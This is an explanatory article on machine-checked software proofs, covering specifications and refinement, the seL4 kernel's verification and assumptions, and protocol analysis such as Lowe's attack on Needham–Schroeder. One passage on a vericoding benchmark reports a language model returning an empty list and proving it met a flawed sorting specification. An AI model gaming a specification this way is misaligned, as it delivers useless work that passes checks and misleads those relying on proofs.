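# Machine-checked proofs of real software: kernels, cryptography, drones, and what carries over to machine-learned components

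## What a machine-checked proof of software establishes

A machine-checked proof of software is a mathematical argument that a program meets a written specification, in which a second program has checked every step. Such proofs come from the field of formal verification, which industry first used on fairly small programs in areas such as transport and defence, where a fault could kill people. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty verified systems that their makers have released or put into production, including compilers, cryptographic libraries, an airport shuttle and aircraft software. The best known is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware).

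A machine-checked proof of software shows that a particular program meets a particular specification under particular assumptions. If the specification is wrong, or an assumption does not hold when the program runs, the program can misbehave even though the proof is valid.

### Specifications, invariants and refinement

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must do or must never do. The implementation is the program that is supposed to meet it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a square-root routine. The caller must supply a number x that is at least 0, and in return the routine must deliver a result with

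Result ≥ 0 and |Result² − x| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the caller chooses. The method of calculation is left open. So is the routine's behaviour when x is negative, since the specification covers only permitted inputs.

To prove that a program meets a specification like this, a verifier works through the code one instruction at a time. If instruction A always leads from states where condition P holds to states where Q holds, and B leads from Q to R, then A followed by B leads from P to R. For systems that run indefinitely, nobody can say in advance how many steps they will take, so the proof also uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

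Huang and colleagues give another example, a stretch of road under repair where traffic runs one way at a time and at most N cars are allowed. The invariant is 0 ≤ n ≤ N, where n is the number of cars currently on the stretch. A car may enter only if the direction is right, a car is waiting, and n < N. Entering raises n by one, and since n was below N before, it is at most N afterwards, so the invariant still holds. A similar check for each other kind of event completes the proof, which then covers any number of cars in any order. If the designer forgets the condition n < N, the proof attempt fails at the state where the road is full and another car enters.

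The designer can now add detail, such as traffic lights at both ends. Refinement is a proof that the abstract description allows every behaviour of the detailed one, so the limit of N cars also holds for the version with lights. Refinement can also connect an abstract description of an operating system to its code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that security properties of seL4 were much easier to prove on the abstract specification than on the code, and that refinement then extended them to the code. Confidentiality properties need some extra care in that last step.

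### Three strengths of claim

"Verified" can mean different things. One fairly modest claim is memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes memory outside the areas that belong to it. This protects against attackers who inject their own code through buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted space. A memory-safe program can still compute wrong answers, as a square-root routine that returns 7 for every input would.

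Functional correctness is a stronger property, meaning that an implementation does what its specification says for every permitted input. Klein and colleagues note that for seL4 it implies termination and the absence of buffer overflows and code injection. What else it implies depends on the specification. The kirancodes blog post *who watches the watchers* reproduces a theorem that, for a verified compression library, compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. The theorem covers more inputs than anyone could test. But two functions that merely copied their input would also satisfy it, and it does not by itself establish what happens when the decompressor receives a damaged file from somewhere else.

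Another kind of claim is a security or safety property of the whole system, such as that no component can change data it has no authority to write. Proving the kernel functionally correct does not by itself establish such a property, because a kernel can faithfully implement a badly designed interface. The property also does not require every component to be functionally correct. An engineer can prove that two components are isolated from each other without proving what either one computes.

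### Proof and testing

A test runs the program on a chosen input. A failed test shows that the program is faulty, but passed tests show that it is correct only if they cover every case. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A proof covers every input by treating the inputs as symbols.

Proofs have the opposite asymmetry to tests. A completed proof establishes that the program is correct, relative to its specification and assumptions, but a failed attempt may mean only that the tool could not decide. No tool can decide the correctness of every program, so in practice people adjust the program, the specification or the proof and try again, much as they would with tests.

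Klein and colleagues argue that testing also depends on assumptions, even though it exercises the real binary. Engineers have to assume that the chosen inputs represent real use, and they usually run the tests on a different machine from the one that will run the software. Their example is an operating system that writes wrong data into its page tables, which the hardware uses to locate each program's memory. A test suite could exercise every decision on every path through the code, as the strictest level of aviation certification requires, and still miss the fault. Testing remains necessary because it is how engineers find out whether the assumptions behind a proof hold for the actual machine.

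### How a program checks a proof

Proofs about real software are usually far too long for anyone to check reliably by reading, so people write them in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (called Coq until March 2025) or Lean. The user states definitions and a theorem, then builds the proof from commands called tactics, which do things like argue by induction, rewrite with an equation or apply an earlier result. A tactic can be a complicated program full of heuristics, but it must produce a derivation made of elementary logical steps, and a small checker accepts or rejects each one. This checker is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated to operating system kernels. Because the checker examines every step, the person or program that wrote the proof need not be trusted. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a project in Lean, explains that the checker rejects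 an invalid proof even when faulty automation produced it.

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares the two main ways to build the checker. Rocq keeps the complete low-level derivation, so a sceptic can write an independent checker and run it on the file. Isabelle belongs to a line of systems that began when computers had about a megabyte of memory and could not hold whole proofs. In these systems a theorem is a protected type of data, and the only operations that produce one are the rules of logic, so the system can discard the proof steps. A sceptic then has no certificate to recheck and must trust the checker that ran.

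Checkers are programs too, and they have had bugs. In July, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, even a false one. Still, a small program that many people inspect is much easier to trust than a proof of several hundred thousand lines.

This arrangement matters more now that AI systems write proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a hardware project in which no human reviews the proofs. Reviewers check only that the proof passed the checker and that the statement is the intended one. The Lean manual advises more caution and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. In its strictest procedure, the user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. A tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the checker, and confirms that it proves that exact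 statement.

None of this helps if the statement is wrong. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separated two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer the first but not the second, which requires comparing the formal statement with an informal intention in somebody's head. The reader can skip the proof but has to read the theorem, the definitions it depends on, and any outstanding assumptions, which deserve particular suspicion. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that a checker will accept a theorem with more hypotheses than its author advertised. If the hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem is true but useless, because no case can satisfy them all.

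*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write programs together with their proofs, contains a neat example. A specification was meant to require a sorted copy of a list with the duplicates removed. What it actually required was a sorted result in which

x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the result).

For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, the intended answer is 1, 2, 3. But the list 1, 3 also qualifies, because both sides of the equivalence are false for the missing 2. The empty list qualifies for every input. The language model returned the empty list and proved it correct, and the checker rightly accepted the proof.

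Some verification tools instead rely on an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether certain logical and arithmetic formulas can be satisfied. To prove that a property holds for all values, the tool has the solver search for values that make it false. If the solver finds some, they are a counterexample, and if it establishes that there are none, the property holds. It may also stop without an answer or run out of time. The user doesn't have to write a step-by-step proof, but unless something else rechecks the solver's answer, the solver becomes part of the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Huang and colleagues trace a verification of Microsoft's Hyper-V, software that runs several operating systems on one machine, through two translation tools to the solver Z3. None of the three is formally verified.

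### A worked example: the midpoint of two numbers

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. Each round computes the midpoint of two positions, lo and hi, as (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. The proof that this lies between them is short. If lo ≤ hi, then adding lo to both sides gives 2lo ≤ lo + hi, and adding hi gives lo + hi ≤ 2hi. Halve both, and

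lo ≤ (lo + hi)/2 ≤ hi.

Rounding down changes nothing, because lo is a whole number. Any proof assistant will accept this argument, since the theorem is true over the integers.

Many programs, however, store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If lo = 2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,100,000,000, both values fit in that range, but their sum, 4,100,000,000, is too large. On a machine that wraps around, the sum becomes 4,100,000,000 − 2³² = −194,967,296. The computed midpoint is then −97,483,648, which is not a valid position in a list.

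This happened in published code. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) recounts that Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a binary search that Bentley had proved correct and tested, but which had an error that went unnoticed for about two decades. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The bug appears only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s, so tests had little chance of finding it. Bentley had described the faulty line as computing an average, which is true for mathematical integers but not when the sum overflows a machine integer.

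The repair is to compute lo + (hi − lo)/2. The verifier now has to show that no intermediate result leaves the 32-bit range and that the answer still lies between lo and hi. This is called the proof obligation. If 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, then hi − lo lies between 0 and hi, so it stays in range. Half of it, rounded down, lies between 0 and hi − lo, so adding lo gives a number between lo and hi, which is also in range. With the values above, the program computes 100,000,000, then 50,000,000, then 2,050,000,000.

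The repaired formula can fail without the assumption 0 ≤ lo. With lo = −2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the subtraction overflows and the repaired formula returns −2,147,483,648, while the original formula correctly returns 0. Binary search is safe because positions in a list are never negative. A programmer who copies the repaired line into code that handles map coordinates loses that guarantee, since coordinates can be negative.

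An SMT solver finds all this without hints about where to look. SBV, Levent Erkok's library for checking Haskell programs with such solvers, includes the midpoint among its examples. Given 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the solver finds that the original sum can overflow, for example when both numbers are 2,147,483,647, which gives a midpoint of −1. It finds no violation in the repaired version and proves that the result equals the midpoint calculated with 64-bit numbers.

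Wraparound on signed overflow is itself an assumption. Java guarantees it, but the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so in 2008 Bloch had to correct the fix he first suggested for C. A proof applies to a model, such as the mathematical integers, 32-bit numbers that wrap, or C as its standard describes it, and the same line of code can be right in one model and wrong in another.

### Four questions to put to every case

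When someone announces that a piece of software has a proof, it pays to ask:

1. Which property did they prove? Huang and colleagues decline to call any system "bug-free", since that would need, among other things, a proof that the specification itself is correct and complete.

2. Which artefact does the proof describe: a design, the source code, or the binary that runs? A guide to Lean by ammkrn notes that a proof about a program needs trust only in the proof checker, but extending it to the compiled program brings in the compiler. In *AI with Authority*, Lean checks the step from the specification to the generated design files, while separate equivalence-checking tools compare later stages of the circuit.

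3. Under which assumptions? For HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, Huang and colleagues list the verifier, the translator to C, the C library and Linux as unverified. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* removes the compiler from the list but keeps the boot code and some handwritten assembly.

4. Who checked the specification, and how? Paulson's particular complaint is with computer security, where researchers have often formalised a protocol in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted. An independent reader can catch some of this. So can tests of the specification against what users expect, or further proofs about the specification itself, of the kind the seL4 team carried out for its security properties.

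## The seL4 operating system kernel

An operating system kernel has full control of the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. In a mainstream system such as Linux, device drivers, file systems and network code also run with full privilege, and the privileged code totals tens of millions of lines. A microkernel contains only the functions that need full privilege. The rest of the operating system runs as ordinary processes, which the kernel isolates from one another, so a faulty driver can do much less damage.

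seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines. It provides threads, address spaces, calls from one process to another, a simple signalling mechanism, limits on processor time, and the handling of interrupts and hardware exceptions. It has no file system and no network code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calls it "the assembly language of OSes", since developers have to build everything else on top.

### Capabilities and memory

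A capability is a reference to one object that the kernel manages, such as a thread or a page of memory, together with the holder's rights over that object. A process must present a suitable capability for every operation, and it cannot forge one because the kernel stores the capabilities itself.

Most systems instead keep a list of who may use each object, which leaves them open to the confused deputy attack. Suppose a printing service has permission to write to the accounts file, and a user without that permission tells the service to send its output there. The system checks the service's permissions and allows the write. With capabilities, the user would have to give the service a capability for the output file, and the user has none for the accounts file.

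seL4 also hands out memory through capabilities. At start-up the kernel keeps a fixed amount for itself and gives the first user process capabilities to all the rest, which is "untyped" memory. If a program wants a new thread, the kernel needs somewhere to store that thread's record, and the program has to supply the space by converting some of its own untyped memory. It can pass on capabilities with equal or fewer rights, and revoke them later. A program that creates thousands of threads therefore uses up its own share of memory and nobody else's.

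### Three descriptions of one kernel

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last.

The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does but not how the kernel does it. It defines the format of arguments down to the bit, because programs depend on that format, but represents the kernel's data as plain sets, lists, trees and functions. Where several outcomes are acceptable, it allows all of them.

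The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The kernel's developers wrote it as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle. They could also run real programs on the prototype with a simulated Arm processor. The translation tool is not part of the trusted base, because the proofs must still show that its output matches the abstract specification and that the C code matches its output.

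The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need a runtime system much bigger than seL4. Another tool translates the C into Isabelle. A mistake in this step would matter because the theorem is about the translated program, so the team modelled C in great detail, with memory as a function from addresses to bytes. The programmers also avoided taking the address of a local variable, calling a function through a pointer, and using goto.

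| Description | Source code | Size in Isabelle | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 lines | about 75 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 lines | about 80 |
| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | 15,000 lines | none |

About 110,000 lines of proof connect the abstract specification to the executable one, and another 55,000 connect the executable specification to the C code. With libraries and generated proofs, the total came to 200,000 lines. *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, puts this at roughly 3,500 printed pages. The proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. It does not cover the other 1,200, which are boot code, or the 600 lines of assembly.

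### One system call at every level

seL4 has a call that changes a thread's priority. For example, a motor controller might have priority 200 and a logging program priority 100, with both ready to run. If a supervising program lowers the controller's priority to 50 and then waits for input, the kernel has to pick another thread to run.

The 2009 abstract specification contains no scheduling policy. It lets the kernel pick any ready thread, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The controller, the logger and the idle thread are all permitted choices, and the change of priority does not affect which threads the kernel may pick.

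The executable specification keeps a separate list of ready threads for each priority and searches from the highest priority down, so it picks the logger at priority 100 over the controller at priority 50.

Klein and colleagues print the C function that moves a thread between these lists. It looks up the controller's old priority, removes the controller from the list for 200 and, if the controller is still ready to run, adds it to the list for 50. It then writes the new priority into the controller's record. So for a few instructions, the controller is in the list for 50 while its record still holds 200. The proof has to show that the lists and the records agree again when the function ends, and that every pointer the code follows is valid.

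To prove refinement between two of these descriptions, the team defined a relation R, which holds between an abstract state σ and a concrete state s when the two represent the same situation. For every kind of step, they then proved:

If R(σ, s) holds and the concrete system can go from s to s′, then the abstract system can go from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds.

In the example, the C code switches to the logger. The abstract specification allows the same switch because the logger is in its set of ready threads, and the two states correspond again afterwards. If the states correspond at the start, they correspond after any number of steps. The team proved this for the C code and the executable specification, and then for the executable and abstract specifications. Together, the two results give the main theorem, that the C code refines the abstract specification.

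The steps include those of user programs. The model lets a user program make any change to the memory and registers it can access, so the theorem holds for malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Therefore, if the assumptions hold, no sequence of calls can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop.

The main theorem guarantees little about scheduling, because a scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification. The refinement proof between the C code and the executable specification rules out such a scheduler by showing that the C code follows the specification's search by priority. Anyone who needs the highest-priority thread to run has to rely on that proof and read the longer executable specification.

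Errors in the abstract specification also carry over to the code. Klein and colleagues accept this, but point out that the specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts, so people can inspect it much more easily. Some classes of bugs, such as bad pointers, cannot occur in the specification.

### The invariants

The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort of connecting the abstract and executable specifications. Proving the correspondence between the two took the other 20%. Some invariants are simple, for instance that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. Others link distant parts of memory. For example, if a capability to reply to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Invariants take so much work because the team had to prove that every kernel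 operation preserves them, including operations that have nothing to do with the data in question.

Some of the hardest parts of the seL4 proof concern memory reuse. Before the kernel turns old memory into a new object, it must ensure that nothing still points to what was there. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and checks only whether the region's untyped capability has any children.

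Klein and colleagues sketch why this quick check is enough. An object is live if it contains references to other objects. Under one invariant, every live object has a capability to it somewhere. Under another, any capability to an object inside an untyped region descends, in the tree, from the capability for that region. So if the region contained a live object, some capability to that object would descend from the untyped capability. An untyped capability with no children has no descendants, so nothing in its region is live.

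Reusing the region is safe only if no reference from elsewhere points into it. In seL4, if object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x. An object that contains no references therefore has none pointing to it, and the kernel can safely reuse its memory. The proof must also show that reuse preserves all of these invariants.

### Effort, defects and speed

Proving the kernel correct took much more work than writing it. The abstract specification took about four person-months, the Haskell prototype two person-years, setting up its translator three person-months, and the C code two person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Of those 11, the refinement from abstract to executable specification took 8 and the refinement to C just under 3. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving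 a similar kernel would take about 6 person-years the next time.

Other totals differ because they count different things. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives around 25 person-years for the whole project, including exploratory work and models the team later discarded, and about 12 for verifying the kernel itself.

The proof exposed faults in the specifications as well as in the code. Connecting the abstract and executable specifications led to about 300 changes in the first and 200 in the second. About half corrected bugs in algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof more convenient. A typical bug was a missing check on user input or a side effect that broke an invariant elsewhere.

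Testing and student projects had turned up 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. None was a flaw in an algorithm, since the team had already verified the executable specification. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places the programmers had forgotten to update. On Arm, for example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code compared the result with null. Such small mistakes could often crash the kernel or create a security hole.

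Processes on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so slow messaging would make a kernel impractical however correct it was. A one-way message in seL4 took 224 processor cycles, or about 0.4 microseconds on the 532 MHz test machine. OKL4 2.1, a related kernel with a hand-written assembly routine for messages, took 206 cycles on the same hardware. The seL4 figure came from an optimised route through the C code, called the fast path, which the 2009 proof did not cover. Proofs for several configurations now include it.

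Changing a verified kernel means changing its proof, and the effort depends more on how much the change interacts with the rest of the kernel than on how much code it involves. A new system call that combined a short sequence of existing calls took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Adding single-use capabilities for replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke several existing invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

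Because of the proofs, nobody should have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. The seL4 Foundation, which now oversees the kernel, claims in *seL4 Proofs* that no functional correctness defect has appeared in that code in over 15 years of testing and use. This is the project's own account, but the code and proofs have been open source since 2014, so outsiders have had plenty of time to contradict it.

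### Designing a kernel for proof

The developers made several choices that kept the proof manageable. The most important was to avoid concurrency, which makes the number of cases in a proof grow very quickly. If other code can run between kernel actions A and B, then A must leave the kernel's data fit for any code that might run, and all of that code must leave the data fit for B.

The verified kernel runs on a single processor, mostly with interrupts switched off. In the priority example, this prevents other code from running while the controller is in one list and its record holds the priority for another. At a few points, the kernel checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it abandons the current operation, handles the interrupt, and restarts the operation, repeating all its checks. Almost all operations are short enough not to need such a point. Destroying an object can take arbitrarily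 long, so the kernel records its progress in the last remaining capability to the object and continues from there.

Leaving memory management to user programs also made the proof easier. The proof has to show that a new object lies inside the region its creator supplied and overlaps nothing else, but not that any program's allocation policy is sensible. A system that depends on a particular memory manager still relies on that manager being correct, which engineers can verify separately.

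All device drivers except the timer's run as ordinary processes, so the proof does not have to cover a large and error-prone body of code. The kernel also keeps the memory for its own data mapped in every address space, so accessing that data does not cause page faults. Klein and colleagues found that these restrictions often made the design cleaner, and some were already common in related kernels to improve speed or memory use. The restriction to a single processor has become the most limiting over time.

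### From a correct kernel to a secure one

A functionally correct kernel can still be insecure, so the team then proved integrity, meaning that a program cannot modify data without authorisation, and confidentiality, meaning that it cannot learn information without authorisation.

Proving confidentiality takes more than the refinement argument above. The abstract specification of 2009 lets the kernel pick any ready thread. A kernel that ran the logger when some secret bit was 1 and the controller when it was 0 would satisfy that specification, but anyone who could see which thread ran would learn the secret. So the proof must also show that choices the specification leaves open cannot depend on secrets.

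In 2013, NICTA, the Australian laboratory where the team then worked, presented a confidentiality theorem for 8,830 lines of C. Given a policy listing which parts of a system may pass information to which others, the theorem shows that information flows only along those routes. It does not cover timing channels, and it requires that devices neither access memory directly nor deliver interrupts.

The guarantee applies between domains, which are groups of programs that run in fixed time slots. If one domain could give up the rest of its slot early, the next could learn something from its own start time. Developers originally had to compile a single, permanent schedule into the kernel, which made the proof awkward to use. In June 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a verified way to load several schedules (Proofcraft, 2026). A system can now use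 long slots during startup and shorter ones afterward.

Another extension removed the need to trust the compiler, GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The team built tools to prove that the compiled binary behaves as the C proof assumes, so they didn't have to verify GCC itself. This technique, called translation validation, relies partly on the SMT solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which give somewhat weaker assurance than Isabelle. It works only with suitable compiler settings.

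All of this protects a system only if someone assigns the right capabilities at the start. Klein describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. Each connection runs through its own copy of Linux, which has around a million lines of code and can access only that network. When the user switches networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines shuts down the running copy, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy. Nobody has to trust Linux, but the manager and the initial assignment of capabilities have to be right.

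At the time, the team had not yet proved that the device's detailed layout matched the simplified model behind the security argument, but it had designed a small language, capDL, for describing such layouts. For some configurations, a verified program now reads a capDL description at start-up and sets up the system to match.

The proofs also had to be extended to new processors, whose registers and page tables differ. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 12.0.0 Release* (2020) added a functional correctness proof for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor architecture. Heiser (2022) dates the proof of the RISC-V binary to May 2021, the integrity proof to July and the confidentiality proof to December. By 2022, there were more than a million lines of proof (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*, 2022).

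### The state of the proofs in 2026

Two long-running projects finished in the summer of 2026. One was a proof of functional correctness on RISC-V for the variant of seL4 that supports mixed-criticality systems, where safety-critical and less critical tasks share a processor. Proofcraft announced the proof on 29 June, though Heiser had not expected it until 2027.

Heiser gives the example of a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processor time. If the loop had the highest priority, the machine could lose network packets while the loop ran. The mixed-criticality kernel can instead let the network driver interrupt the loop, but for no more than 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver then takes at most a fifth of the processor, and if nothing else interrupts the loop, it finishes in about 25 milliseconds. The new proof shows that the code implements these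 time limits as specified. To show that a loop meets its deadline, engineers also need an upper bound on how long the kernel's operations take. That bound comes from a separate analysis, which researchers recently redid for some RISC-V processors.

On 21 August, Proofcraft announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm (AArch64), having announced the functional correctness proof in 2024 and the integrity proof in 2025. The table combines these announcements with the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and, for compiled binaries, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. A dash means none of these sources lists a finished proof.

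| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes (August 2026) | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes, fast path in progress | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes (June 2026) | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | in progress | – | – | – |
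| 64-bit x86 | yes, without fast path | – | – | – |

On 64-bit Arm, the security proofs extend only to the C code, so users still have to trust the compiler. A "yes" in the table applies only to particular build settings. The proof covers one C file, which the build system generates from the sources for a given configuration, and changing an option can produce a file that the proof does not cover. On 32-bit Arm, only the build for the Sabre Lite board has every proof in the table.

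No configuration of seL4 that uses several processor cores has a proof yet. seL4's maintainers have found defects in the existing multicore version. The verification team is working on a simpler arrangement, a static multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. Lewis (2024) set out a plan to let people use several cores early and strengthen the assurance step by step. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

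### What the proofs still assume

The seL4 project publishes its remaining assumptions:

- The handwritten assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines of it on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
- The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct initial state.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores recent address translations.
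- The kernel's own memory accesses behave as the model supposes. The team proved conditions that should ensure this, but Isabelle cannot tell whether the list of conditions is complete.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can travel. The project knows that this is false, since the model omits timing, and Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, describes work towards a proof that would deal with it.

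The assumption about devices is particularly inconvenient because network cards and disks commonly write to memory directly, so a faulty driver could make a device overwrite the kernel. Many machines have a hardware unit, the IOMMU, that can limit which memory these devices access, but none of the verified configurations accounts for it. Developers who want the guarantee must verify the drivers for these devices or do without the devices.

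In July 2026, one of the proof's assumptions about caches turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes the fix for a fault that let a program with enough capabilities crash the kernel by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The fault affected every earlier version on 32-bit Arm outside hypervisor mode, including verified configurations, because the proof assumed that cache operations were harmless. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, for release 17.0.0 the maintainers then audited the code that the proofs don't cover, and the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the problems fixed in that release.

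### Other verified kernels

People had tried to verify kernels long before seL4. In the late 1970s the UCLA Secure Unix project aimed, like seL4, to prove functional correctness by refinement. Klein and colleagues report that the project completed 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years, and that its simplifications made the kernel about ten times slower. A later project, KIT, completed a proof of an implementation, but for an idealised kernel of 320 lines.

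CertiKOS, from Yale University, handles the concurrency that seL4 avoided. Its 2016 version runs on several processors and protects shared data with locks. The developers divided the kernel into many thin layers and used Rocq to prove each one against the interface of the layer below. They reasoned about one processor at a time, assuming the others would follow certain rules, then proved that every processor does follow them. This method requires many intermediate specifications.

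Hyperkernel, which researchers at the University of Washington presented in 2017, removes most of the manual proof. Each of its 50 system calls finishes within a fixed number of steps, so an SMT solver can check every possible path. To achieve this, its designers had to change the interface. When a Unix program duplicates its reference to an open file, the kernel searches for the lowest free number to give the copy. In Hyperkernel, the program supplies a number and the kernel only checks that it is free, which needs no loop. The method suits small kernels that run on one processor. It would not work for an operation like object destruction in seL4, which has no fixed limit on its number of steps.

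The company Neutrality is building Atoll, a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine) for cloud hosting. Atoll extends the seL4 proofs and aims to guarantee isolation between customers who share a server. The seL4 Foundation already describes Atoll as formally verified, but did not specify in its announcement which configurations the proof covers or which hardware assumptions it depends on.

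## The design of TLS 1.3 and other security protocols

The seL4 proofs concern programs that share one machine. Data that leaves the machine crosses networks where an attacker may read, delay, alter or forge messages. The data's safety depends on a security protocol, a set of rules for what two parties send each other and how each responds. TLS, which protects web traffic, is the most widely used.

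To prove a protocol secure, researchers model these rules from the standards document and show that no attacker can bring about some bad outcome, such as learning a session key. The proof does not cover the programs that implement the rules, which have to be verified separately. Heartbleed, a memory bug in one TLS library, let attackers read secrets from web servers, and no proof about the protocol's messages could have ruled it out.

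### Two models of the attacker

In the symbolic model, cryptography is perfect and the attacker controls the network. Messages are expressions instead of strings of bits. If Enc(m, k) stands for the message m encrypted with the key k, the model contains the equation

Dec(Enc(m, k), k) = m

and offers no other way to recover m. The attacker can take messages apart, build new ones, replay old ones, and use any key already learned. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, explains why analysts idealise the encryption: if it were weak, no protocol could be secure, and they are looking for attacks that go around it.

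The symbolic model treats a key as indivisible, so it cannot represent an attacker who learns 100 bits of a 128-bit key and has only 2²⁸ possibilities (about 268 million) left to try. The attacker can also use only the equations that the modeller supplies. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues point out in *SoK* that leaving out a valid equation implicitly weakens the attacker.

In the computational model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any efficient algorithm. An attacker could always succeed by a lucky guess, so a security theorem bounds the probability of success. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every attacker that runs for at most time t succeeds with probability at most ε.

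To prove such a bound, cryptographers change the protocol in small steps until the attacker has nothing left to work with, for example because the session key is now a random string unrelated to any message. If step i changes the attacker's chance of success by at most εᵢ, then

P(success against the real protocol) ≤ P(success at the end) + ε₁ + … + εₙ.

Each εᵢ rests on an assumption, such as that nobody can efficiently forge a signature. The resulting proof is stronger than a symbolic one but takes much more work, so analysts often restrict it to a simplified core of the protocol. Barbosa and colleagues note that real attacks often lie outside that core.

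### Needham–Schroeder and Lowe's attack

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that was meant to assure two parties of each other's identity. Everyone has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that each party generates for a single run. Leaving out the steps that fetch public keys, it has three messages:

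1. Alice → Bob: {Nₐ, Alice}, encrypted for Bob
2. Bob → Alice: {Nₐ, N_b}, encrypted for Alice
3. Alice → Bob: {N_b}, encrypted for Bob

Only Bob can read the first message, so Alice concludes that he is there when Nₐ comes back. Bob concludes the same about Alice when N_b comes back, because only she can read the second message.

The protocol stood for 17 years, and a published proof claimed that it was correct. Then Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, described Alice, Bob and an intruder to FDR, a program that checks refinement by exploring every possible sequence of events. His intruder was also an ordinary user of the network, with whom Alice might start a session. The specification for Bob's side allowed him to accept a session with Alice only if Alice had started one with him. FDR found a sequence that violated it. With the intruder named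 Mallory, it runs:

1. Alice → Mallory: {Nₐ, Alice}, encrypted for Mallory
2. Mallory, posing as Alice → Bob: {Nₐ, Alice}, encrypted for Bob
3. Bob → Mallory, posing as Alice: {Nₐ, N_b}, encrypted for Alice
4. Mallory → Alice: the same message, unopened
5. Alice → Mallory: {N_b}, encrypted for Mallory
6. Mallory → Bob: {N_b}, encrypted for Bob

Mallory cannot read Bob's reply, but Alice can. It looks exactly like the reply she expects from Mallory, so she decrypts it and sends Mallory N_b. Without anyone breaking the encryption, Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, who has never tried to contact him.

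Lowe's repair has Bob add his own name to the second message, making it {Nₐ, N_b, Bob}. When Mallory forwards the message, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Mallory's and stops.

FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol, but it had searched only a system with one initiator and one responder, each limited to a single run. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply one on the small system. He needed this proof because some protocols are secure for a given number of sessions but insecure for more. Newer tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin can handle an unlimited number of sessions, although they may run forever.

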